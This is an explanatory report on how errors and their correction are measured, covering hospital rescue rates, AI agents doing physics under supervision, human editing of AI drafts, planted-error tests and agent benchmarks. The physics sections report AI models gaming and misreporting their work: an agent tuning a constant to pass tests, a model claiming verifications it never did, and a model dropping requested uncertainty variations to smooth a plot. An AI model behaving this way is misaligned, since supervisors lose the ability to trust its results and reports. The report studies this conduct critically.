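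The researchers may be right, since observers also rated the staff's communication higher after the training. But there was no control group, and the two periods covered different months of the year, so doctors could have made more errors in the second period. There was only one harmful incident in each period, too few to settle the question. The researchers had predicted a fall in reports but also took the rise as good news, so the count could hardly have been evidence against the training. An independent check of the records before and after, like the one in Sydney, would have been more informative. It would have been even more necessary if managers had set a target for fewer reports, since staff can meet such a target by not reporting errors.

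### Failure to rescue

Deaths after surgery are common enough for hospitals to compare, and the differences are large. Researchers often divide these deaths according to whether the patient first had a complication, such as pneumonia. The failure-to-rescue rate is the share of patients with a complication who die. A hospital's death rate is then

death rate = complication rate × failure-to-rescue rate + share of all patients who die without a recorded complication.

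*Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* covers 6,413 patients in a British audit of emergency bowel surgery. Complications occurred in 55.1% of patients, and 24.3% of those with complications died (13.4% of all patients). Another 2.7% of all patients died without a recorded complication, so the total death rate was 16.0% after rounding.

The best-known comparison of hospitals is a 2009 study by Ghaferi and colleagues, which used American surgical data from 2005 to 2007. According to the summary in *The Perioperative Surgical Home*, death rates ranged from 3.5% in the hospitals with very low mortality to 6.9% in those with very high mortality. Complication rates were similar in the two groups, but among patients who had a major complication, 12.5% died in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% died in the high-mortality ones.

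Differences in mortality between these hospitals therefore mainly reflected what happened after a complication occurred, including how quickly staff recognised it and how well they treated it. A hospital that responded to a high death rate only by trying to prevent complications might have worked on the wrong problem. The complication rate alone would also have been misleading, because it made the two groups look equally good. The arithmetic is similar to that of the two teams writing reports, although a complication is not necessarily anyone's error, and rescuing a patient is not quite the same as intercepting an error.

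More recent studies also find large differences. *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) analysed five years of Swiss data on 41,506 patients. After adjustment for known risks, the odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospitals as at the best. Some of this difference could still come from differences in patients' health that the data did not include.

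Rescue can apparently get worse without a visible change in mortality. *Impact of Residents’ Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* (2026) examines a surgical service after its junior doctors left. Deaths within 30 days did not increase, but after adjustment for other factors, the junior doctors' absence predicted more failures to rescue, possibly because the remaining staff noticed complications later. The unadjusted figures showed no significant difference, so this result depends on the statistical model and is weaker than the American finding.

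Failure to rescue is also less useful where most deaths occur without a recorded complication. In *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, a study of 184,214 injured patients in Japan, 10.2% of patients with complications died, compared with 2.8% of those without. But only 12.7% of patients had a complication, so about two-thirds of the deaths were among patients with none recorded. The rate also depends on how thoroughly a hospital records complications. If staff start recording mild ones they used to ignore, the failure-to-rescue rate will fall even if the same patients die.

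## Physics research done by AI under an expert's supervision

Physicists don't usually publish a list of the errors they corrected on the way to a result, but two who each supervised an AI model through a whole project have come close to doing so. One project produced a program that agrees with an established one to about 1%, and the other produced a particle-physics paper that other researchers now use. The models did nearly all the programming and calculation. Someone reading only the finished program or paper could not tell how many serious errors came before it.

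### A cosmology program built in 57 sessions

In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program does the same calculation as an older one called CLASS-PT, but in a form that lets other software work out how the result responds to small changes in the inputs.

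The work took 12 days and 57 sessions. Each session started without memory of the earlier ones, so the agent kept a shared log of what it had tried. Tests written before the code compared every function's output with CLASS-PT's. Nguyen also prohibited "fudge factors", numbers that have no meaning in the theory and only make a test pass, and required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters, such as the amount of matter in the universe.

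The finished program calculates nine curves, called power spectra, that describe how strongly matter and galaxies cluster at different scales. At one standard set of parameters, the average deviation from CLASS-PT is 0.5% or less for each curve. The largest deviation anywhere is 1.43%.

Nguyen counted 15 problems that came up during the work. The agent resolved ten by itself, usually by comparing intermediate values with CLASS-PT's until it found where they diverged. In one of these, it had stored a table by rows when the software expected columns. The physicist sped up the fixes for two more by noticing that a result had the wrong overall size, which comparisons of the curves' shapes had missed. The agent needed the physicist for the remaining three, which involved redesigning part of the program, rejecting an unjustified constant, and choosing the formula that replaced it.

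This count is a poor measure of how the agent spent its sessions. For 33 of the 57 sessions, from session 24 to session 56, the agent tried to repair six of the nine curves within a design that could not produce them.

The difficulty arises because astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion toward or away from us. Clustering therefore looks different along the line of sight than across it, and the six curves describe clustering in maps with this distortion. Sound waves in the early universe also left a faint regular pattern in the positions of galaxies, which later motions have blurred. The agent's design assumed that this blurring was the same in every direction, but in a map based on redshifts it is stronger along the line of sight. Nguyen's formula makes the blurring term (1 + *f*)² times as large along the line of sight as across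 it, where *f* is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. If *f* is 0.7, that is a factor of about 2.9.

Errors in the six curves ranged from 8 to 86%. The agent adjusted coefficients, added terms and changed the integration method, but each change that improved one curve made another worse. Its log was orderly and contained no repeated attempts, so no single entry would have looked wrong.

Nguyen asked the agent to consider whether the design could represent the physics at all. The agent reaffirmed the design and kept adjusting coefficients. It abandoned the design only when the physicist brought up direction-dependent blurring. In a single session, it then built a new design that calculated the clustering at a series of angles and combined the results, and the errors fell to 1–2% or less. The agent had found the relevant part of CLASS-PT in its first sessions but had chosen to copy a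 simpler part.

Nguyen later made it a rule to ask for human review after about five to ten sessions without progress, which would have stopped this search at around session 30. To apply such a rule, someone has to track errors from session to session.

### The constant 0.27

After the redesign, two curves were still off by 1–2%. The agent put an adjustable number, α, into one term of the formula and tried values between 0 and 1. It kept 0.27 because that value gave the smallest worst-case error. All nine curves were then within 1% of CLASS-PT, every test passed, and the agent saved the change to the project.

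A simpler program shows the problem with this. Suppose an online shop's software should look up the sales tax for each buyer's region, but the programmer forgot to write the lookup. All 500 test orders come from a region with an 8% tax. If the programmer multiplies every price by 1.08, all 500 tests pass, and so would another 5,000 orders from the same region. But buyers from regions with a different tax rate would pay the wrong amount.

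The constant 0.27 had the same defect. The agent had left the old blurring, which was the same in all directions, in one part of the formula. The constant compensated for this at one set of cosmological parameters and one redshift, but the right compensation changes with both. With *f* at 0.7, the blurring term is 2.9 times as large along the line of sight as across it. If *f* were 0.5, it would be 2.25 times as large, but the constant would still be 0.27. The agent had also chosen the number to minimise the errors that the tests measured, so passing the tests was hardly evidence that it was right.

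Nguyen exposed the problem by asking what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had just copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that the number came from neither. Nguyen also describes a numerical check in which setting α to zero raised errors above 1% in curves that had been fine before, a sign that the constant was masking a fault in the program's structure. The correction, made 50 minutes after the constant was introduced, took three lines of code that applied the direction-dependent blurring to the remaining part of the formula. All nine curves then passed without an adjustable number.

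The rule against fudge factors had applied throughout. The agent apparently saw α as an ordinary free parameter. The theory has several such parameters, but each represents a specific physical effect.

It is less clear why the tests at other parameter values did not catch the constant, since Nguyen says they were in use from the start. The paper gives no figure for the error that 0.27 would cause elsewhere, so the prediction that it would fail there rests on a convincing physical argument but not on a measurement.

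A grader who looked only at agreement with CLASS-PT would have passed both versions and might have preferred the wrong one. The wrong version's worst error was below 1%, compared with 1.43% for the correct one, although the two figures may use different definitions of error. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, because agreement with CLASS-PT was good evidence of correct physics until the agent picked a number to maximise that agreement.

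### A particle-physics paper in 110 drafts

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a project from the last two weeks of December 2025. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, guided Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation he was confident he could do himself. He gave only text prompts and edited no files. After 110 drafts, he had a paper that he estimates would have taken him three to five months without AI.

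The calculation concerns the particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, from 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. If the collision produces only three particles, C cannot exceed 3/4. Near that value, at a feature called the Sudakov shoulder, the standard approximation fails. The paper's purpose was to correct the prediction there.

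The project's plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude completed seven of the 14 tasks in the first stage and said it was ready for the second. When Schwartz pointed out that it had skipped half the tasks, Claude agreed at once. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations and plots that looked professional. Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree, instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree.

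The worst error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depends. This factorization formula splits the prediction into parts for the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation, so that physicists can calculate each part separately. Claude had carried over something from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the error right away. He needed hours to confirm that the treatment of the jets was wrong, and Claude then corrected it after a two-sentence prompt. A count of prompts would therefore badly understate how much work this correction took.

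Claude also reported checks it had not done. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler known calculation, it kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, it had simplified a formula so much that one comparison was bound to succeed. Some of the results that Claude falsely called verified may have been right anyway, which would make those checks latent failures, but others were wrong. Schwartz eventually led Claude through the field's standard cross-checks one at a time, and each revealed bugs.

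He also had two other AI models, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, check the calculations. The models caught errors in one another's work, and agreement among all three was usually a good sign. But in a few cases all three missed the same terms, just as two software inspectors can overlook the same defects.

### Two plots that looked alike

The paper's main plot shows the corrected prediction with a shaded uncertainty band. Such a prediction depends on several energy scales that physicists must choose, although an exact calculation would not. Physicists therefore repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and shade the range of the results, so a wide band indicates that the prediction is rough.

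Schwartz had told Claude to vary the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them. It then decided that the curve wasn't smooth enough and adjusted it, and the resulting plot looked excellent.

The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), varies the hard scale between half and twice its central value. It also varies three other settings, on a grid of 495 combinations in all. The resulting band is about ±15–20% near the shoulder. Schwartz writes that the final plot looks similar to the faulty one but is correct.

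Suppose a grader's rubric requires this plot to show the corrected prediction, include uncertainty bands, and have a smooth curve above 3/4. The faulty plot and the correct one would probably both get full marks. The faulty plot would not deserve them, because it contains a residual error that the rubric is too coarse to detect. Full marks would be right for the correct plot, but they would not reflect that Claude had earlier left out part of the uncertainty and altered the curve.

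A better rubric could solve the first problem, for example by requiring the grader to read the code and confirm that it varies the hard scale. The grader could also redo the calculation and compare the width of the band, but this would take an expert because nobody had published the answer. Even an expert who found nothing wrong with the final plot would not learn about the earlier one.

The paper credits Claude with all the calculations, done under a physicist's supervision, but contains no list of corrections. The acknowledgments include the soft function, which describes low-energy radiation, among Claude's calculations, but according to the blog post, GPT solved the integral and Claude incorporated it.

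At least one small slip remains in the final paper. The text places the three jets in the *xz*-plane, but the momenta listed below lie in the *yz*-plane. The slip seems harmless, since the later formulas correctly use *x* as the direction out of the plane. A careful reader can find errors like this one in the paper itself, but not the dropped hard variations.

### How reliable are the two accounts?

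Each account describes a single project and relies mainly on what the supervisor reported. Neither supervisor could count errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic published Schwartz's post on its website, although much of the post is unflattering to Anthropic's model.

Nguyen's numbers are exact, but the record behind them is incomplete. The development log lists the fixes but not who proposed them, and the session transcripts had been deleted before anyone examined them. The division of credit therefore rests on the physicist's memory, checked against the agent's review of its own logs. The itemised list also differs from the totals in the text. It marks 11 events as autonomous, two as sped up and two as needing the physicist, but one of the 11 is a mistake the agent made, the introduction of the constant 0.27. Nguyen accepts that a reasonable count could be from 13 to 15. None of this changes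 the main story, but a figure such as "the agent resolved two-thirds of the problems" deserves little weight.

Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's ability in making the program trustworthy. One project can't establish that, because the rules and the type of agent stayed much the same throughout. A different model might have chosen the right part of CLASS-PT at the start. Nguyen also acknowledges a bias, because the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck. The paper records no case in which the physicist was wrong.

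*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, has a much better record. It includes every message between one scientist and a team of AI agents during three X-ray experiments totaling more than 50 hours. An automated audit then used a language model to identify, for each correction, who had introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it.

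The coordinating agent introduced 45 to 61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught many of its own. Agents' errors that the scientist caught made up 18% of all corrections in the first and third experiments and 8% in the second. These shares are fairly small, but some of the errors would have been hard for the agents to notice. In the third experiment, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The coordinating agent correctly confirmed that the setting was in place, but the setting had no effect. The scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 mm, and another agent then found and corrected the fault in the program.

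The agents also corrected the scientist, who had given them a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. Of all corrections, 32 to 41% concerned only a mistaken statement, such as a misread result, and required no change to the code or settings. A total that doesn't separate these corrections would exaggerate how much repair the experiments needed.

The audit covers only one scientist and one instrument. A human annotator who checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events fully agreed with only 62 to 86% of them. Like the hospitals' logs of cancelled orders, the audit includes only errors that someone caught, so it can't show what share of all errors was caught.

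To guard against numbers like 0.27, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, told an agent reproducing a published particle-physics analysis not to use the published results as targets. They also fixed the definitions before comparing the results. The agent's four main results were within about 2% of the published ones. Nguyen's agent, by contrast, had the reference values in its tests and could tune a constant to match them. But nothing enforced the instruction Gao, Jiang and colleagues gave, so their agent could still have looked up the published results.

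Gao and colleagues also list problems that arose during the work. In one, the simulation software changed the masses of pairs of particles when it imported data, and the agent traced the cause by comparing import methods. But they did not record how much time the humans spent on supervision. So although the 2% agreement is good evidence about the results, readers can infer little from it about how much supervision they required.

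### Forty-nine correct answers out of 50

The two supervised projects used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are much better at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average of under $3 each.

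Astra missed one problem, which none of the five agents solved. It initially seemed to have gotten several others wrong too, but when the experts rechecked, they found that the errors were in their own solutions and Astra's answers were right. With a model this good, Schwartz would probably have had far fewer wrong factors and missing terms to correct, so it would be a mistake to apply his project's error rates to current models.

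The score is still a final-quality grade, because Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once and graded only its final numerical answers. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both got 46 problems right, but Opus produced 7.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) and Astra 1.0 million. Readers can't tell from the score whether the extra output was careful checking, false starts or a wordier style.

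For someone considering working without a reviewer, though, this score is more useful than the quality of the two supervised products. No human corrected the agents' work before grading, so the one wrong answer in 50 gives an estimate of the rate of errors that remain without a reviewer. The client of the two report-writing teams had no way of knowing that rate. The number of errors Astra corrected itself doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as it keeps correcting them. The estimate is rough because, with 50 problems and one run each, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

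It also applies only to problems of the same kind, with a clear question and a single answer that a program can check. Nguyen's agent was good at those too, but got stuck when it needed to question its own design. Chandra and colleagues write that current agents are not good at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, and that human experts still have to guide them. They base this on their own experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify it.

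*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from longer projects. It tested agents on 56 tasks that physicists had based on their own research. The agents had to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper without human help. A program checked the numerical results, and an AI reviewer read the paper and the trajectory to see whether the work met a list of essential requirements. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its runs but passed both checks in only 27.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 39.3% and 23.2%. For both models, about 40% of the runs with correct numbers failed the AI review. Some of the requirements concern the paper, such as its use of earlier research, so not all of these failures were hidden faults in the process.

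Physicists also read the records of 168 Astra runs and found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of the 143 that the graders had originally failed. In a typical case, an agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. Other agents kept adjusting the wrong setting while looking for a bug. These faults closely resemble Claude's empty verifications and the 33 sessions of adjusted coefficients, though the model was newer. The physicists also found that the graders had failed nine runs by mistake, and correcting those raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

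## People correcting AI drafts: equal final quality, unequal correction

Nguyen and Schwartz could describe the errors in their physics projects because each supervised one AI model closely and then wrote about it. Most people who correct AI drafts don't write such an account. Researchers comparing many of these people usually record something simpler, such as the length of the conversation with the AI or the number of words the person changed. Some also plant errors in a text and count how many a reviewer finds.

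### How long the conversation was

*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) compared the quality of work that people did with AI to the amount of conversation it took (the "interaction cost"). In 184 sessions, people used an agent built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or summarise earlier research for a paper. In another 42, people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large collection of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart. An AI model graded the finished work with a rubric, and its scores correlated fairly well with those of two of the researchers (0.68 for the first group and 0.74 for the second).

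The formula for the cost counts tokens:

interaction cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens

The user's tokens represent the effort of writing, and the agent's tokens represent the effort of reading its replies. The agent's tokens get half the weight because people read faster than they write. Imai and colleagues then combine cost and quality in an index:

productivity = z(quality) − z(interaction cost)

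Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a session lies above or below the average for its task. Suppose travel plans have an average quality of 3 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average cost of 10,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 8,000. Three invented users might then score as follows:

| | User's tokens | Agent's tokens | Cost | Quality | z(quality) | z(cost) | Productivity |
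|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Ben | 4,000 | 28,000 | 18,000 | 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have equally good plans, but Ben's took nine times as much effort. Ben and Cleo get the same productivity score, although anyone who had to go on the trip would prefer Ben's plan. The index gives quality and effort equal weight. Imai and colleagues report that their main findings hold with other weights, but it is safer to look at quality and effort separately.

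The real differences were much larger than in this example. A client who saw only the travel plans in the top quality group would have rated them all equally good, but the interactions that produced them used from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70.

User ratings would not have reliably revealed the difference either. Imai and colleagues checked whether six kinds of user rating were lower for sessions that took more effort but produced work of the same quality. Only one, satisfaction with the agent in the first group of sessions, clearly fell as effort rose. In the chart task, people who had longer conversations were more confident in the result, even though it was no better.

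Long conversations can be useful, however, depending on the task. Sessions with a higher cost tended to produce better summaries of earlier research (a correlation of +0.55) and, to a lesser extent, better travel plans (+0.27). Cost had little relationship with quality for data tables (−0.13), and higher-cost sessions tended to produce worse charts (−0.48). A plausible reason is that someone summarising research can use each exchange to add a paper or improve a comparison, whereas a long conversation about a chart more often indicates debugging or a hypothesis that isn't working out.

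The interaction cost doesn't count errors either. A user might spend 10,000 tokens exploring destinations without the agent making a mistake, or correct a serious mistake in one line. In Schwartz's project, the formula would count the two-sentence prompt that corrected the central error but not the hours spent confirming it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens don't measure the effort of judging whether an answer is correct.

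They also labelled what each message did, which comes closer to a record of corrections. Users repaired a misunderstanding 0.22 times per session on average in the quarter of sessions with the highest productivity scores, compared with 0.83 times in the lowest quarter. But the productivity score penalises long sessions, so the lowest quarter contains more long conversations, which have more of almost everything, including repairs. Agents in productive sessions also spent more of their turns asking clarifying questions, but this is hard to interpret for the same reason, since those sessions were shorter and agents asked the same number of questions per session, 1.81, in both groups. Asking early might well prevent misunderstandings, but it would take an experiment to establish that.

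### How much of the draft people changed

Translators corrected machine drafts long before chatbots existed, and researchers in that field have a standard way to measure the correction. The human-targeted translation edit rate, which *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) credits to a 2006 paper by Snover and colleagues, starts with a person who changes a draft just enough to make it acceptable. Then

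edit rate = number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected version.

An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of a word, or the move of a phrase to another place.

Suppose a machine translates an instruction in a French leaflet for patients as "Take two tablets every day before meals with water," and a translator corrects it to "Take one tablet every day after meals with water." The translator has replaced three of the nine words, so the edit rate is 33%.

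Now suppose the leaflet does call for two tablets before meals. The draft is correct, but the translator prefers "Swallow two tablets daily before food with water." This takes three replacements and one deletion, and the new sentence has eight words, so the edit rate is 50%. The dangerous draft gets a lower edit rate than the correct one because the rate measures how many words were changed, regardless of how much harm an error could cause.

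Instructions to make only necessary changes should prevent some of this, but editors differ over what is necessary. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, specialists in language technology had an average edit rate more than ten points higher than people who study, teach or practise translation. This may be because the second group knew the established guidelines for correcting machine drafts. *DivEMT* (2022), which covers translation from English into six languages, found that the share of sentences left unchanged varied widely between translators as well as between languages.

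The number of edits also measures only one kind of effort. *Time Is Effort* (2025) distinguishes technical effort, such as keystrokes and edits, from the time a correction takes and the thought it requires. These often rise and fall together. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators used 59% fewer keystrokes and 63% less time when they started from a machine draft than when they translated from scratch, and the final quality was similar. They also paused 63% less often, but their average pause was 12% longer. Other research associates long pauses with harder thinking, so the drafts seem to have removed most of the routine work and left a higher proportion of difficult decisions.

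A translator may spend two minutes checking whether a term is right and then leave it alone, which adds nothing to the edit rate. For this reason, some of the researchers reviewed in *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) prefer editing time as a measure of mental effort. Automatic scores of draft quality can't reliably replace either measure. They correlated moderately to strongly with effort in the English–Hindi study, but *DivEMT* found that they matched effort poorly across languages. Vietnamese drafts, for example, had high automatic scores but needed many edits.

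*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, or better. But when hospitals tried them, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), about research covering 146,000 patient conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing the reply themselves.

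A low edit rate can mean either that the draft was good or that the editor missed its errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first analyst checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks better by the measures described so far, with a shorter time and no edits, but has delivered both errors.

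### How many planted errors reviewers caught

An editor may make few corrections because the draft was good or because the editor was careless. To tell which, someone has to know how many errors the draft contained. Researchers can have independent experts check the text before and after review. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the reviewers fixed about 88% of the faulty ones. Researchers can also plant errors in the draft, which takes less work because they already know where the errors are.

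*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists looked for errors that the researchers had put into 200 radiology reports. The errors included missing words, added words and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7% and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1 seconds.

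These rates may be too optimistic for everyday work with AI, where people are trying to finish a task and not just find mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the results of a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem trustworthy, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

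When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was deliberately wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Real AI systems may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and the radiologists were judging images rather than text, so the exact figures don't carry over to other work. But the experiment shows that people who can do a task well on their own may still be poor at correcting a wrong suggestion.

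Omissions are particularly hard to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions in medical texts, even with the source document beside them. In another study, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could notice from the report alone, and their catch rates ranged from 42 to 92%.

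AI reviewers have the same weakness to a greater degree. In the paper's tests, researchers planted one error in each of several hundred clinical notes. One AI judge, which they had told to check both accuracy and completeness, flagged 90.9% of the notes with added or altered facts but only 19.9% of those with a missing fact. An overall catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the planted errors. A reviewer that catches 90% of wrong facts and 20% of missing ones would catch 76% of the errors in a test with 80 wrong facts and 20 missing ones, but 55% in a test with 50 of each.

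The share of errors a reviewer catches also means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to every sentence will catch every error. One automatic method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* flagged 98.7% of the notes that contained no planted error.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several current AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so they often missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms.

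Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 20 real ones in the same document. The reviewer caught 80% of the planted errors, so the document probably contained about 25 real errors, and about five remain. This resembles the capture-recapture estimate from two software inspectors, with the planted errors in place of the second inspector. It works only if the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Litvak doesn't know whether that is true of the errors in the psychology papers, and few people who plant errors know whether it is true of theirs.

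### Why reviewers might deliver the same quality from better drafts

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo uses a simple mathematical model to work out how long a sensible reviewer would spend on a draft. In the model, a draft contains at most one error and the reviewer searches steadily, so the chance of not having found an existing error after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. A found error takes *R* minutes to fix, and a missed one takes up *c* minutes of someone's time later.

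Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The chance of finding an error in the next minute is roughly the chance that one is still there divided by κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

residual error rate = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, which gives a residual error rate of 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 30% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 18 minutes. If only 3% do, about six minutes are enough. About 0.85% of the finished briefs will contain an error in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the draft error rate. The only benefit of switching to the better AI model would be saving about 12 minutes of checking per brief, and the client would see no improvement in quality. Checking stops being worthwhile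 only when the draft error rate falls below 0.85%, and any further reduction in draft errors then reduces errors in the finished briefs.

This depends on the reviewer knowing how often the drafts are wrong. A reviewer who believes the rate is 3% when it is 30% will check for 6 minutes instead of 18 and let errors through in about 8.5% of briefs. That is ten times as many as a reviewer who knew the true rate would miss, though the work looks faster.

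Lijo tested part of this by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. It switched abruptly between checking and not checking, instead of adjusting its effort gradually as the theoretical model predicts. Lijo points out that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Still, Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and a mistaken belief about the error rate might partly explain why they accepted so many wrong ones.

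A planted-error test may overestimate the catch rate if the reviewers know they are being tested, because they will expect errors and look harder than usual.

### Reproducing published research in 103 teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment to measure both a final result and the errors people found along the way, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the main results of a published study in economics, political science or psychology, look for errors in its code or data, and propose two further checks of its conclusions. The organisers had chosen studies that they knew contained coding errors, which were not public at the time.

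Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
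| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results at about the same rate. But the human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the study's conclusions. The difference in the number of minor errors found could easily be due to chance.

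The two measures can differ because a team can fully reproduce a result without noticing that the study is wrong. In this experiment, reproducing a result meant running the original code on the original data and getting the published numbers. If the code accidentally leaves out everyone over 60, it will leave them out again, and the numbers will match. On average, the 103 teams missed about 85% of the known errors.

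The difference in major errors is less certain than the two averages suggest. After adjustment for the teams' skills, software and other factors, AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata did much better than all the others, so the human-only advantage may not extend to every kind of team. When Brodeur and colleagues counted only the errors they had known about in advance, AI-assisted teams missed four percentage points more of them than human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance.

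It is also unclear why AI assistance would have made people worse at finding errors. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors, although these differences were not statistically significant. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had relied on ChatGPT and looked less carefully themselves. Nobody earned anything extra for finding errors, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have tried less hard once they could leave part of the responsibility to the AI.

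In focus groups held the following year, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had made the work faster. On average, their teams had taken 11 minutes longer than the human-only teams to reproduce the results, though the difference was not statistically significant. Like the ratings that Imai and colleagues collected, these impressions did not accurately reflect the time or effort the work had taken.

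The paper appeared in 2026, but the experiment ran from February to November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. AI models have improved a lot since then. The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of 100 planted errors without human help, though finding errors in a paper's text is a different task from finding them in its code. A team with a current model might well find more major errors than a team without one, so the 2024 result is weak evidence against using AI for this work today.

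## Customer-service agents graded on the final database record

The translators, radiologists and researchers who worked with AI drafts could correct an error before it did harm. An AI agent that cancels flights and issues refunds by itself may have no such reviewer, so a company has to rely on tests it ran beforehand. One common test is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates conversations with customers of an airline or an online shop.

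In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom company whose customers have to carry out some steps on their own phones. Its scoring can also include statements about the conversation, but it still mainly tests whether the right records changed. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, 26 require the agent to make a change and 24 require it to refuse one.

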